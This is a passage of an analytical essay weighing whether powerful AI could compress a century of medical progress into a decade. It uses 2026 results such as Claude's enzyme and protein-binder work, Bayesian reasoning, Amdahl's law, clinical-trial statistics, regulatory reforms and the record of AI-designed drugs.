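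METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the effect of such help at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the difference, but had no controlled experiment to prove it.

That figure is a useful yardstick for Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology. AI research is close to the ideal setting for AI, since most experiments run on computers and the researchers get the best models first. If progress there is about twice as fast, a tenfold speed-up in biology, which relies on animal and laboratory experiments, needs much stronger AI than the models of October 2026. Amodei could answer that the models are improving quickly and that the figure was presumably lower a few months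 ago.

These systems have the raw mathematical ability that his definition of powerful AI requires. The definition also requires an AI that can work alone for days or weeks, and agents that finish 35% of tasks lasting most of a working day are not reliable enough for that. But success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so this particular shortcoming will probably be gone before a deadline in the mid-2030s.

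### Results from the laboratory bench

Results in biology have been less spectacular so far, but some extend beyond computer work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template), chose 3,500 systems that looked promising, and wrote reports on 20.

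One of the 20 came from viruses that infect bacteria. Next to the enzyme's gene, an agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats, similar to the pattern that first drew attention to CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists then found that the repeats produce separate short pieces of RNA when the virus infects a cell. The repeats therefore seem to have some use, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that their function is unknown.

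Credit for Anthropic's result is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude heavily while finishing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that the company understates how much people guided the search. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic said in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them.

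Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. But Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts organise it. If he is right, the search is evidence that AI can be a very fast assistant, but much weaker evidence for the AI Amodei described, which would do a biologist's whole job.

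The finding is at an early stage. Researchers first saw CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and a CRISPR treatment was approved 36 years later. At ten times that speed, Claude's enzyme would lead to a similar treatment in 3.6 years, by about spring 2030. That would strongly support Amodei's argument, but the lack of a treatment by then would be only weak evidence against it, since most odd patterns in DNA never lead to a medicine.

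Anthropic's protein-design experiment, published in August, is better evidence because outside laboratories could have proved it wrong. Claude had to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude worked for one or two days at a time, choosing where on each target the binder should attach, running publicly available design programs and discarding weak candidates. People approved requests such as network access but gave no scientific advice after the work began.

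Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Claude succeeded with 14 of the 15 targets. For one target, the protein RBX1, 40% of one Claude model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of those people entered in an earlier competition. But all 90 designs for a smooth, flexible bacterial protein failed.

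Claude did start with a good deal of help. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) says he wrote the working knowledge of a design campaign into a single long prompt, though he didn't tell Claude where the binders should attach or what shape they should have. Most of the targets were also popular with protein designers and had plenty of published work to learn from.

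Biohub, the research organisation that Zuckerberg and Chan founded, has had results similar to Anthropic's. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models* (2026) reports that Biohub used its own freely available models to design binders for five targets in cancer and immunology. The binders worked in the laboratory, and Biohub (2026) says they bind their targets as tightly as a medicine would need to.

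A binder is only the beginning of a drug, as Anthropic itself says, and small proteins of this type are not yet a standard kind of medicine. Even a huge speedup in drug design has a limited effect on total development time. Anthropic said in June that its Mythos 5 model had sped up aspects of drug design about tenfold, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. If that were true of everything between choosing a target and finishing a molecule, which takes 4.5 of the 13.5 years in Paul and colleagues' model, the total would fall to about 9.5 years.

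### Checks that take minutes and checks that take years

Most of AI's best results in 2026 came in work that someone can check quickly, and Anthropic says the same about recent AI discoveries in general. A proof-checking program, for example, can test a proof in minutes.

Quick checks let an unreliable agent produce reliable results. If an agent succeeds at a task 46% of the time and can tell when it has succeeded, four independent attempts would produce at least one recognized success about 91% of the time (1 − 0.54⁴). Without a check, it would have four answers and no way to choose between them. Real agents tend to repeat their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but retrying with a check explains how a model that fails half the time can still prove theorems.

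Researchers in these fields also find mistakes quickly. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results on 6 October, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. By contrast, about three years passed between the encouraging results for Elan's Alzheimer's vaccine in mice and the decision to stop vaccinating patients.

The table shows how many checks fit into ten years if each has to finish before the next begins. Ten minutes for a proof or program is a round number. The figure for binders comes from *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*, in which Twist Bioscience reports testing 1,260 of them in less than three weeks. The times for drugs are Paul and colleagues' averages.

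| Item | Time for one check | Checks in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or program | 10 minutes | more than 500,000 |
| Protein binder | 3 weeks | about 170 |
| Drug in Phase II | 2.5 years | 4 |
| Drug from target to approval | 13.5 years | 0 |

Companies can run many trials at once, and would if they had enough money. This helps when the trials are independent, but when researchers need the result of one failure to decide what to try next, they still get only about four attempts in a row.

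凤凰网's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese article on how far medical AI has got, points out that diagnosis and treatment are different kinds of problem. A program that reads a scan has to identify what is wrong with the patient now, and a doctor can often confirm the answer. Recommending a treatment requires predicting what would happen with and without it. No patient can show both outcomes, so researchers run trials that compare groups of patients. The article also notes that radiology accounts for 723 of 950 medical AI devices that American regulators had authorised, or about three quarters. Those devices work with digital images, and many of their tasks have definite answers.

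Laboratory checks can also mislead. Shaywitz notes that two laboratories can run what looks like the same experiment on the same type of cell and get materially different answers. Computer analysis of biological data can go wrong too. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that takes a gene's position from the wrong version of the genome. The program would still run and produce a tidy result, but the whole analysis may be meaningless.

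AI's skill in mathematics could still help medicine. Models that reason well about one subject often reason well about another, and better reasoning between experiments should mean that researchers need fewer of them. Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed published speed-ups and estimated that the AI of 2025 could make biomedical research about twice as fast. They thought future systems might speed up mental tasks by up to 100 times and physical ones by up to 25 times, before allowing for limits such as the pace of living cells.

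They also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who found large gains plausible in writing and publishing papers but doubted them in designing and carrying out experiments. All eight thought scientists' slowness to adopt new tools would be a serious bottleneck. Their doubts about design already look somewhat dated after the protein results, but those about carrying out experiments have held up better, because Claude still needed two companies to make and test its proteins.

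Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility that AI will replace some experiments with simulations. Amodei and Hassabis are counting on something like this. If a simulation could reliably forecast what happens in patients, a check that now takes years would take minutes, and the skills AI has shown in mathematics would carry over almost completely. But researchers would first need results from patients to show that the simulation was right.

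### What the evidence does to each half of the discount

The results of 2026 justify a much smaller discount on capability than was reasonable even a year earlier. Doubts remain about AI's judgment, its reliability over long projects and its ability to do laboratory work. But someone who gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by the early 2030s should probably now put it at around 90%.

Promises that AI will turn discoveries into treatments still deserve almost the same discount. The binders are some evidence in AI's favor, because they show it doing a real step of drug development that other people then tested. But by the distinction Koller draws, Claude has shown only that it can design very good binders, not that it can find the right targets for them.

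The first illustrative example of the discount multiplied a 50% chance of powerful AI by a 20% chance of cures in time to get 10%. Raising the chance of powerful AI to 90% gives 18%. Proving a theorem, even a famous one, can't raise the total above 20% unless it also raises the chance of cures in time.

### How much the evidence should move a sceptic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. It starts with the odds before the new evidence and multiplies them by a ratio:

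new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the promise is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 comparable promises came true on time, so the old odds are 1 to 19. If the evidence of 2026 is five times as likely when the promise is true as when it is false, the new odds are 5 to 19, or a probability of about 21%. If it is only 1.5 times as likely, the new odds are 1.5 to 19, or about 7%.

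Suppose 10 of 200 promises come true, and impressive technical results appear beforehand in 9 of those 10 cases. If such results also appear in 34 of the 190 failures, then 9 of the 43 promises with impressive results come true, or 21%. If they appear in 114 of the failures, 9 of 123 come true, or 7%.

Optimists and sceptics can agree on every result in this example, including that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems, and still reach very different conclusions. They disagree about how often progress like that is followed by a medical promise that still fails.

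The old record allows a rough estimate, because the technology itself fell short in only one of the four failed promises. If the technology is strong in three quarters of failures and in all successes, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3, and the probability of success rises from 5% to less than 7%. Four cases are far too few to make this estimate reliable. An optimist can also object that cheaper gene sequencing was never the same kind of evidence as a machine that solves a Millennium Prize problem.

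The ratio also depends on why a person doubted the promise. Suppose two people start at 5%. One gave powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving in time and, if it did, a 20% chance of delivering the cures. The other gave it a 70% chance of arriving in time, but only a 7% chance of then delivering the cures on schedule. If the evidence convinces both of them that powerful AI is coming, the first person goes up to 20%, as if the ratio had been almost five, and the second goes up to only 7%, as if it had been about 1.5.

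For a promise with a deadline in 2036, the second person's reasons are closer to what went wrong in the past, so the ratio should be nearer 1.5 than five. It should be higher for a promise with a 2060 deadline or no deadline, because many past failures of translation were really delays, and more of the benefit would have time to arrive.

An estimate can easily come out too high in two ways. The first is to treat each new result as separate evidence. Three updates with a ratio of 1.5 would raise 5% to 15%, but someone who has already seen AI prove famous theorems should not be very surprised when it also does well at physics calculations. The second is to count AI's strength twice. Suppose an optimist argues that today's AI belongs in a better reference class, with a base rate of 25%, and then applies a ratio of five for the results of 2026. The probability rises to 63%, but the optimist has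 used those results twice, because they were also the reason for choosing the better class.

Evidence from patients could move a sceptic much further. Seven successes among twelve drugs in Phase II would be about nine times as likely if AI had doubled the usual 29% success rate as if it had made no difference. A sceptic could accept that AI was producing better drugs and still doubt that they would defeat most diseases within ten years.

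## How far medicine can speed up when trials take years

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei complained that getting from a good idea to a treatment can take decades. 赵 reports that he again promised a century of progress in ten years, and this time he restored the condition that the AI must be powerful enough. Suppose AI meets that condition and expert thinking becomes almost free. How much sooner patients get treatments then depends on how much of those decades people spend thinking rather than waiting.

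### A research project with almost no thinking time

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated that the AI of 2025 could roughly double the speed of biomedical research. They worked this out for a single project, which they divided into nine tasks: reading the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, getting ethical approval, doing the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and getting it published. They counted only doing the experiment as physical work. They then searched five years of literature, up to March 2025, and found 20 measured speed-ups in 16 publications.

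Most of the speedup figures were either below threefold or very high. The team used the low ones to estimate what AI could already do across a whole project, and the high ones to set upper limits of 25-fold for physical tasks and 100-fold for mental ones. The high figures come from narrow tasks. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. An automated chemistry laboratory did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate, mostly because it worked round the clock on 16 samples at once.

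To see what this does to a whole project, the team used a simple formula:

total time = (time AI can shorten ÷ speed-up) + time nothing can shorten

They applied it to a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of them spent waiting for living things to grow or change.

| Speed-up from AI | Mental work | Laboratory work | Waiting | Total | Overall gain |
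|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 9 months | 3 months | 36 months | none |
| 2x for both | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 | 1.8x |
| 100x for mental work only | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 | 3x |
| 100x for mental work, 25x for laboratory work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 | 10x |

The last row matches Amodei's guess of a tenfold speedup, but only because the project involves so little waiting. If nine of the twelve laboratory months had been spent waiting, the same AI would have made the project less than four times as fast.

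Scientists can shorten some of the waiting too. According to McCarty, copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because the usual bacterium takes 20 minutes to divide. A species from a salt marsh divides in under ten minutes. But human cells divide only about once a day, and bacteria can't replace them in most medical experiments.

The eight senior researchers who doubted large gains in experimental work were judging by projects they had led, which took six years on average. All seven who gave an opinion on designing experiments thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same about forming hypotheses. Seven also thought 25-fold was too high for doing the experiments. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time".

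Even for writing papers, only four of the eight found a 100-fold speed-up plausible. In one study that Hebenstreit's team cites, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it. AI could do that reviewing in minutes, but journals would have to allow it.

The twofold estimate is probably out of date, because the review predates the models of 2026. The upper limits are less outdated, since they already assume AI that does expert work almost unsupervised. A bigger problem with the tenfold figure is that the imaginary project ends with a published paper, when a drug has usually not yet been tested in patients.

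### Amdahl's law

The team's formula is a version of Amdahl's law, named after the American computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If only part of a job gets faster, the rest of the job limits the total gain:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. However large s gets, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

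According to figures Narasimhan gave the *Financial Times*, the average drug takes 12 years, four of them in discovery, so p is one third. Doubling the speed of discovery cuts the total to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up cuts it to 8.4, and instant discovery cuts it to 8. An AI that finds drugs instantly would therefore save only about five months more than one that finds them ten times as fast, and it would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast as it is now.

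A tenfold speedup would cut the whole process from 12 years to a little over 14 months. Even if discovery were instant, animal tests, three phases of human trials and the regulator's review, which now take eight years, would have to fit into those 14 months.

### Many drugs at once

Amdahl's law concerns how long one job takes, and optimists can fairly reply that a health service needs more than one drug. The American computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar reply to Amdahl in 1988. He pointed out that people with a faster computer usually take on a bigger problem in the same time, rather than finish the same small one sooner. Weather forecasters, for example, produce more detailed forecasts. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws to people working with AI agents, and suggests that agents will often help people do more routine work rather than finish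 one difficult project sooner.

Amodei relies on the same reply when he counts mainly on more projects finishing each year, rather than on each one finishing sooner. A pipeline can deliver a great deal each year even if each project takes many years to get through it.

It does have to fill up first, though. Suppose powerful AI arrives and immediately makes the discovery of drug candidates ten times as fast, while getting a candidate through testing and approval still takes eight years. A candidate found on the first day reaches patients at the end of year eight. Only candidates from the first two years are approved by the end of year ten, and two years of discovery at ten times the old rate makes 20 years' worth, not 100. In general:

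years' worth of AI-era discoveries approved = discovery speed-up × (years since AI arrived − years from candidate to approval)

Patients would also receive eight years' worth of older drugs already in the pipeline, for a total of 28. That would be a wonderful decade for medicine, but well short of even the low end of Amodei's 50 to 100 years. The other 80 years' worth of AI discoveries would arrive by year 18. Someone who accepts all of Amodei's claims about discovery but none of his claims about trials should therefore discount mainly the date of his promise, rather than its size.

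If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2030, the deadline in the investor video would pass before any AI-era candidate had completed the eight years.

Under the same formula, faster trials look extremely valuable. With discovery running at ten times the old rate, each year cut from the wait brings another ten years' worth of discoveries to patients within the decade. Cutting the wait from eight years to five would raise the total to 50 years' worth, the low end of Amodei's range.

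All this assumes that hospitals and companies can test ten times as many drugs, and recent experience is not encouraging. *Uneven Frontiers*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in the field, reports that the number of drug candidates roughly doubled in a decade while American approvals stayed at around 50 a year. Companies crowding onto the same targets may explain part of that. But the consulting firm Bain found that trials had lengthened by more than a third over a decade, and that more than half of the sites that run them were short of capacity.

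Money might be the easier shortage to fix. Given Paul and colleagues' costs and the trade group's success rates, the human trials behind 50 approved drugs cost about $37 billion. Ten times as many trials would cost about $370 billion a year, and more at today's prices. That is still less than the $540 billion that Javorsky says companies would spend building superintelligence in 2026.

Finding the patients would be harder. Joseph Unger and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial. Ten times as many trials of the same size would need about 70% of them. Amodei also worries about capacity. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI would discover drugs so fast that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up".

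### Drugs that barely work

Amodei makes a good argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs "barely work or ambiguously work". Researchers need enormous studies to tell a small benefit from luck, and regulators then have to weigh that benefit against the side effects. A drug that worked very well would get through trials and approval much faster.

The statistics support him. In a trial that compares survival in two equal groups, what counts is the number of deaths, and the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is:

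deaths needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. A trial of a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth (r = 0.8) needs about 630 deaths. If the drug halves the death rate (r = 0.5), the trial needs only about 65, so it can be much smaller, or finish much sooner, or some of both. Better drugs would therefore also ease the shortage of patients.

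Imatinib, a drug for a blood cancer called chronic myeloid leukaemia, won American approval in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient received it in June 1998. It blocks the faulty protein that drives the cancer. In its first trial, 53 of 54 patients on an adequate dose saw their blood counts return to normal.

Three years is still three times what Amodei has in mind. He thinks his compressed century can tolerate delays such as "~1 year end-to-end for a drug", and his example is the Covid-19 vaccines. Even sofosbuvir, the hepatitis C drug, took six years to get from the lab to approval.

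One reason is that a large benefit doesn't reveal rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a certain side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. With 65 people, they could rule out only harms that affect more than about one in 20. Dying patients may accept that uncertainty, but healthy people taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's disease probably shouldn't.

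In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a campaign for more and faster trials, objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She points out that a company has to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals and follow them for the planned time however good the drug is. She is replying to the interview with Patel, and says Amodei predicted one-year trials. According to the transcript, Patel proposed the year, and Amodei said only that trials would go much faster "but not infinitely fast". Her criticism still applies to Amodei's 2024 essay, where he wrote of about a year.

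Teslo's best evidence is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, using rats whose ovaries they have removed, and about 84% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III, compared with 58% of all drugs. AI optimists hope for something close to this in other diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs left in late-stage development. Even people with weak bones don't break them very often, so to show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

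High costs may not be the only reason there are few new drugs, since doctors already have several that work, including cheap ones. But the case shows that even a drug that is very likely to succeed can take years to prove effective.

Higher success rates could also speed up trials, so Teslo separates success from speed a little too sharply. Companies test drugs one phase at a time largely because most drugs fail, and a company that was confident in its drug could afford to overlap the phases. On the earlier figures, each approved drug requires six or seven drugs in Phase II but only two in Phase III. Starting Phase III for all six or seven without waiting for Phase II results would cost up to $700 million more per approved drug, roughly doubling the cost of the human trials. If AI raised the Phase II success rate from 29% to 58%, the extra cost would fall to about $200 million. Better drugs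 would therefore make it much cheaper to shorten development, even if each patient still had to be followed for just as long.

### Measuring something sooner

The most direct way to shorten a long trial is to measure something that changes earlier. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about, such as the amount of HIV in the blood instead of death from AIDS.

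Surrogates already influence which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, which compared blood cancers with solid tumours such as lung and breast cancers. American regulators had relied on surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research money. The economists estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%, because a company's patent keeps running during the trial.

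Cholesterol is a fairly good surrogate for heart disease. Regulators approved the first drugs that imitate a broken PCSK9 gene in 2015 because they lowered cholesterol. In 2017, a trial of more than 27,000 people proved that one of them prevented heart attacks and strokes. By then, patients had been able to take the drug for about two years.

Relying on surrogates can also kill people. Doctors in the 1980s knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that made the heartbeat regular. When American researchers later tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the surrogate.

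AI might find better surrogates in the records of old trials, but Teslo doubts that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures, and she blames the delay on companies keeping their trial data separate, weak funding, and a slow and opaque approval process. Someone would still have to persuade companies to share their data, even if an AI could analyse it in an afternoon.

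### Finding the right patients

A trial can also be smaller if researchers choose patients who are likely to benefit. Genentech tested the breast cancer drug trastuzumab only in women whose tumours made too much of a protein called HER2, as roughly one in five breast cancers do. The main trial needed 469 women. If the company had tested women regardless of their HER2 levels, and only one in five could benefit, the average benefit would have been a fifth as large. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the average benefit, so the trial would have needed about 25 times as many women, or nearly 12,000.

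Selecting patients this way works best for cancers and genetic diseases, where a test can show whether a patient has the fault the drug corrects. It helps less when nobody knows which patients will respond, as with most mental illness.

AI could also find patients faster. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that matching software will relieve the shortage of trial participants by reading medical records that staff now search by hand. But Bijan Salehizadeh, a health-care investor, told Primack and Rychlewski he feared that AI would help only with easy jobs, such as statistics and writing documents for regulators, and not with "the big stuff" of enrolling patients at hundreds or thousands of sites.

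He may be right about the products that companies now sell. But much of the work he describes, such as negotiating with hospitals, setting up sites and checking data, is paperwork and conversation, and the powerful AI that Amodei describes could do nearly all of it. This is probably where AI would save the most time in human trials. It could cut recruitment from years to months, but trials would still have to wait for patients' diseases to progress.

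### What regulators can change

On 15 September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a pilot programme for the step just before human trials. A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first file an Investigational New Drug (IND) application. The programme will pair companies with experienced research institutions, and FDA staff will review parts of each application as they are finished instead of waiting for the whole (FDA, 2026).

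The FDA has only 30 days to object once it receives an application to start human trials. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, explains that the agency's pilot is mainly meant to speed up the work before those 30 days begin. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pilot Targets Faster Early-Stage Drug Trial Starts* (2026) reports a hoped-for saving of 6 to 12 months. Saving a full year would make a 12-year process only 9% faster, and the pilot does not shorten Phase II or III.

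Teslo would go further and copy Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator. Industry leaders have told her informally that trials there start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as in the United States. The FDA is also trying to replace some animal tests with AI models and human cells grown on chips. In May it proposed lighter safety testing for certain cancer drugs before human trials.

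Later in the process, time could be saved between phases, when companies usually stop for months to analyse one trial and design the next. In April the FDA announced plans to follow trial results as they come in, starting with two studies (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*). One of them, run by AstraZeneca, has already sent usable data, and mHealthSpot's *FDA launches real-time clinical trials to speed up drug development* suggests that the method could eliminate the pauses between phases.

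The final review can also be faster. eMarketer's *Prescription drugs may get to market faster under a new FDA plan* describes vouchers that cut it from a typical 10 months to one or two. Regulators have worked at that speed before, when they approved the HIV drug indinavir in 42 days in 1996.

Together, these modest changes could do more for the compressed century than any further gain in intelligence. If the pilot saves a year, closing two six-month gaps saves another and a faster review saves eight months, the wait from candidate to approval would fall from eight years to about five years and four months. With tenfold discovery, the decade would then deliver about 47 years' worth of AI-era drugs instead of 20. This estimate is generous because the pilot and the vouchers cover only a few drugs so far, and regulators would have to review ten times as many applications while working much faster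 on each.

According to 赵, Narasimhan thinks regulators might also ask for less evidence if researchers could show that they reliably predict what a drug will do in the body, though he still expects tests in animals and people to be unavoidable. Showing that the predictions are reliable would itself take trials.

### From Covid-19 to Alzheimer's disease

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that trials can go much faster, but nearly every shortcut was available at once. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and regulators reviewed the data as it arrived. The vaccines also worked extremely well.

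Covid-19 vaccine trials also moved faster because the virus was so widespread. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020 and eventually enrolled about 43,000 volunteers. By mid-November, 170 of them had caught Covid-19, 162 on the placebo and 8 on the vaccine, which was enough to show in under four months that the vaccine worked. Zika vaccines reached human trials in 2016, but the epidemic faded before anyone could show that one worked.

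Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months. Trial volunteers took two doses three or four weeks apart, so approval that fast would have left hardly any time to count infections. To meet that deadline, either researchers would have had to infect volunteers deliberately, or regulators would have had to approve the vaccines based on antibodies in volunteers' blood.

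Alzheimer's disease has almost none of these advantages. Patients decline slowly and unevenly. In the main trial of lecanemab, a newer drug that removes amyloid, researchers had to follow nearly 1,800 people for 18 months to detect a 27% slowing of that decline. Amodei's essay forecasts that the disease will be prevented, which takes longer to prove. In 2014 American researchers began giving another amyloid drug, solanezumab, to people who had plaques in their brains but no dementia. They followed each person for about four and a half years and reported in 2023 that the drug had not worked.

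To estimate how much of this time AI and regulators could remove, suppose optimistically that animal tests, Phase I and the final review together take one year, recruitment takes six months, and a single trial replaces Phases II and III. An Alzheimer's treatment that needs 18 months of follow-up would then take three years in total, and a preventive drug that needs four and a half years of follow-up would take six. The table applies the throughput formula, again with a tenfold increase in discovery. The last column shows how many times researchers could take a drug through the whole process and use the result to design the next one.

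| Type of drug | From candidate to approval | AI-era discoveries approved by year ten | Full rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drug today | 8 years | 20 years' worth | 1 |
| Alzheimer's prevention, best case | 6 years | 40 years' worth | 1 |
| Alzheimer's treatment, best case | 3 years | 70 years' worth | 3 |
| Vaccine during an epidemic | 1 year | 90 years' worth | 10 |

Amodei says his compressed century needs "a few tries". Vaccine researchers would have time for them, as would researchers working on hepatitis or on leukaemias like the one imatinib treats, where a blood test shows within months whether a drug is working. Researchers testing drugs for solid tumours would have time for fewer, and how many would depend on how reliably a shrinking tumour predicts longer life.

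Researchers trying to prevent Alzheimer's would have time for only one full round of trials. They could test dozens of drugs at once, but this would help little if the drugs all relied on the same mistaken idea about the disease, as many amyloid drugs may have. Proving that a drug extends life would take even longer.

A trustworthy early test for Alzheimer's would change this more than anything else on the list. Researchers can already detect plaques long before memory fails by measuring proteins in the blood. But validating such a test for prevention requires a drug that prevents the disease, which nobody has found yet. If a trial that could validate the test began the day powerful AI arrived, it would take about six years, leaving only the last four years of the decade for drugs that benefited from the test to reach patients.

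## How AI-designed drugs have done in patients

Quicker trials help patients only if the drugs being tested work. Companies have been testing what they call AI-designed drugs in people since January 2020, which provides some direct evidence on whether AI makes a drug more likely to work. Dozens of these drugs have finished Phase I, but only about ten have finished Phase II.

### What counts as AI-designed

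If American regulators approve zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, many news reports will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. pharmaphorum expects the decision in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). Nimbus discovered the compound, which dates from 2020, and later sold it to Takeda. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not describe it as the "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

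Nimbus worked with Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, and Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024) describes the technology as physics-based. The software simulates the atoms of a protein, a candidate molecule and the water around them. It changes the molecule into a slightly different one in small steps and adds up the energy this takes, once inside the protein and once in plain water. The difference between the two totals shows which molecule binds more tightly:

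ratio of binding strengths ≈ 10^(energy difference ÷ 1.4)

The predicted energy is typically off by about 1 kilocalorie per mole, so the predicted ratio is often wrong by a factor of five. That is still accurate enough to help chemists choose which molecules to make first. Unlike AlphaFold, which learned from known protein structures, this calculation relies mainly on the laws of physics. Nimbus combined it with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds.

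Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammation signals in immune cells. AI didn't have to find this target. Geneticists already knew that people born with a less active version of TYK2 are less likely to get psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb was testing another TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, which reached the market in 2022. The hard part was blocking TYK2 without also blocking closely related proteins, because blocking those can cause serious side effects.

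Zasocitinib is an effective drug for psoriasis. Its two main Phase III trials had 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya 2026, *Q&A*). After 16 weeks, about 70% of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 36.5% of patients and Sotyktu in 13.9% (Campbell 2026, *EADV 2026*). Koller's complaint about better molecules for the wrong targets doesn't apply here, since the target was right and the older drug fitted it less well. But some injected drugs already clear psoriasis at least as well, so for many patients the gain is the convenience of a pill.

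Whether any AI-designed drug is on sale depends on what counts as AI-designed. The FDA had not approved one by 18 November 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last checked. China has given conditional approval to a Covid-19 pill from Westlake University, which Diario del Pueblo's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026) calls the country's first innovative drug developed with AI. Huang Jing, a biologist at Westlake, told the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that her team screened 49 billion compounds in the laboratory and found more than 100 promising ones. Chemists would normally have made and tested them all, but the team used an AI model to pick nine, and six of those strongly blocked the virus's main protein-cutting enzyme. Two more years of improvements followed.

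The project took three and a half years from discovery to the end of trials, which is very fast. But Pfizer took less than two years to get Paxlovid, which blocks the same enzyme, from the start of work to emergency authorisation in December 2021. Pfizer had an older molecule from the 2003 SARS outbreak to build on, and the pandemic made patients easy to find. Huang herself said that AI had cut costs but had not yet really transformed drug development.

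Under a looser definition, the first approval came in 2022. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a British company, used its software to look for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19 and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. A British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients later found that it cut deaths by 13%, and the FDA approved it for Covid-19 in 2022. Chemists had made the molecule years earlier without AI, so the software contributed only the useful suggestion to try it against Covid-19.

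### Good results in Phase I, ordinary ones in Phase II

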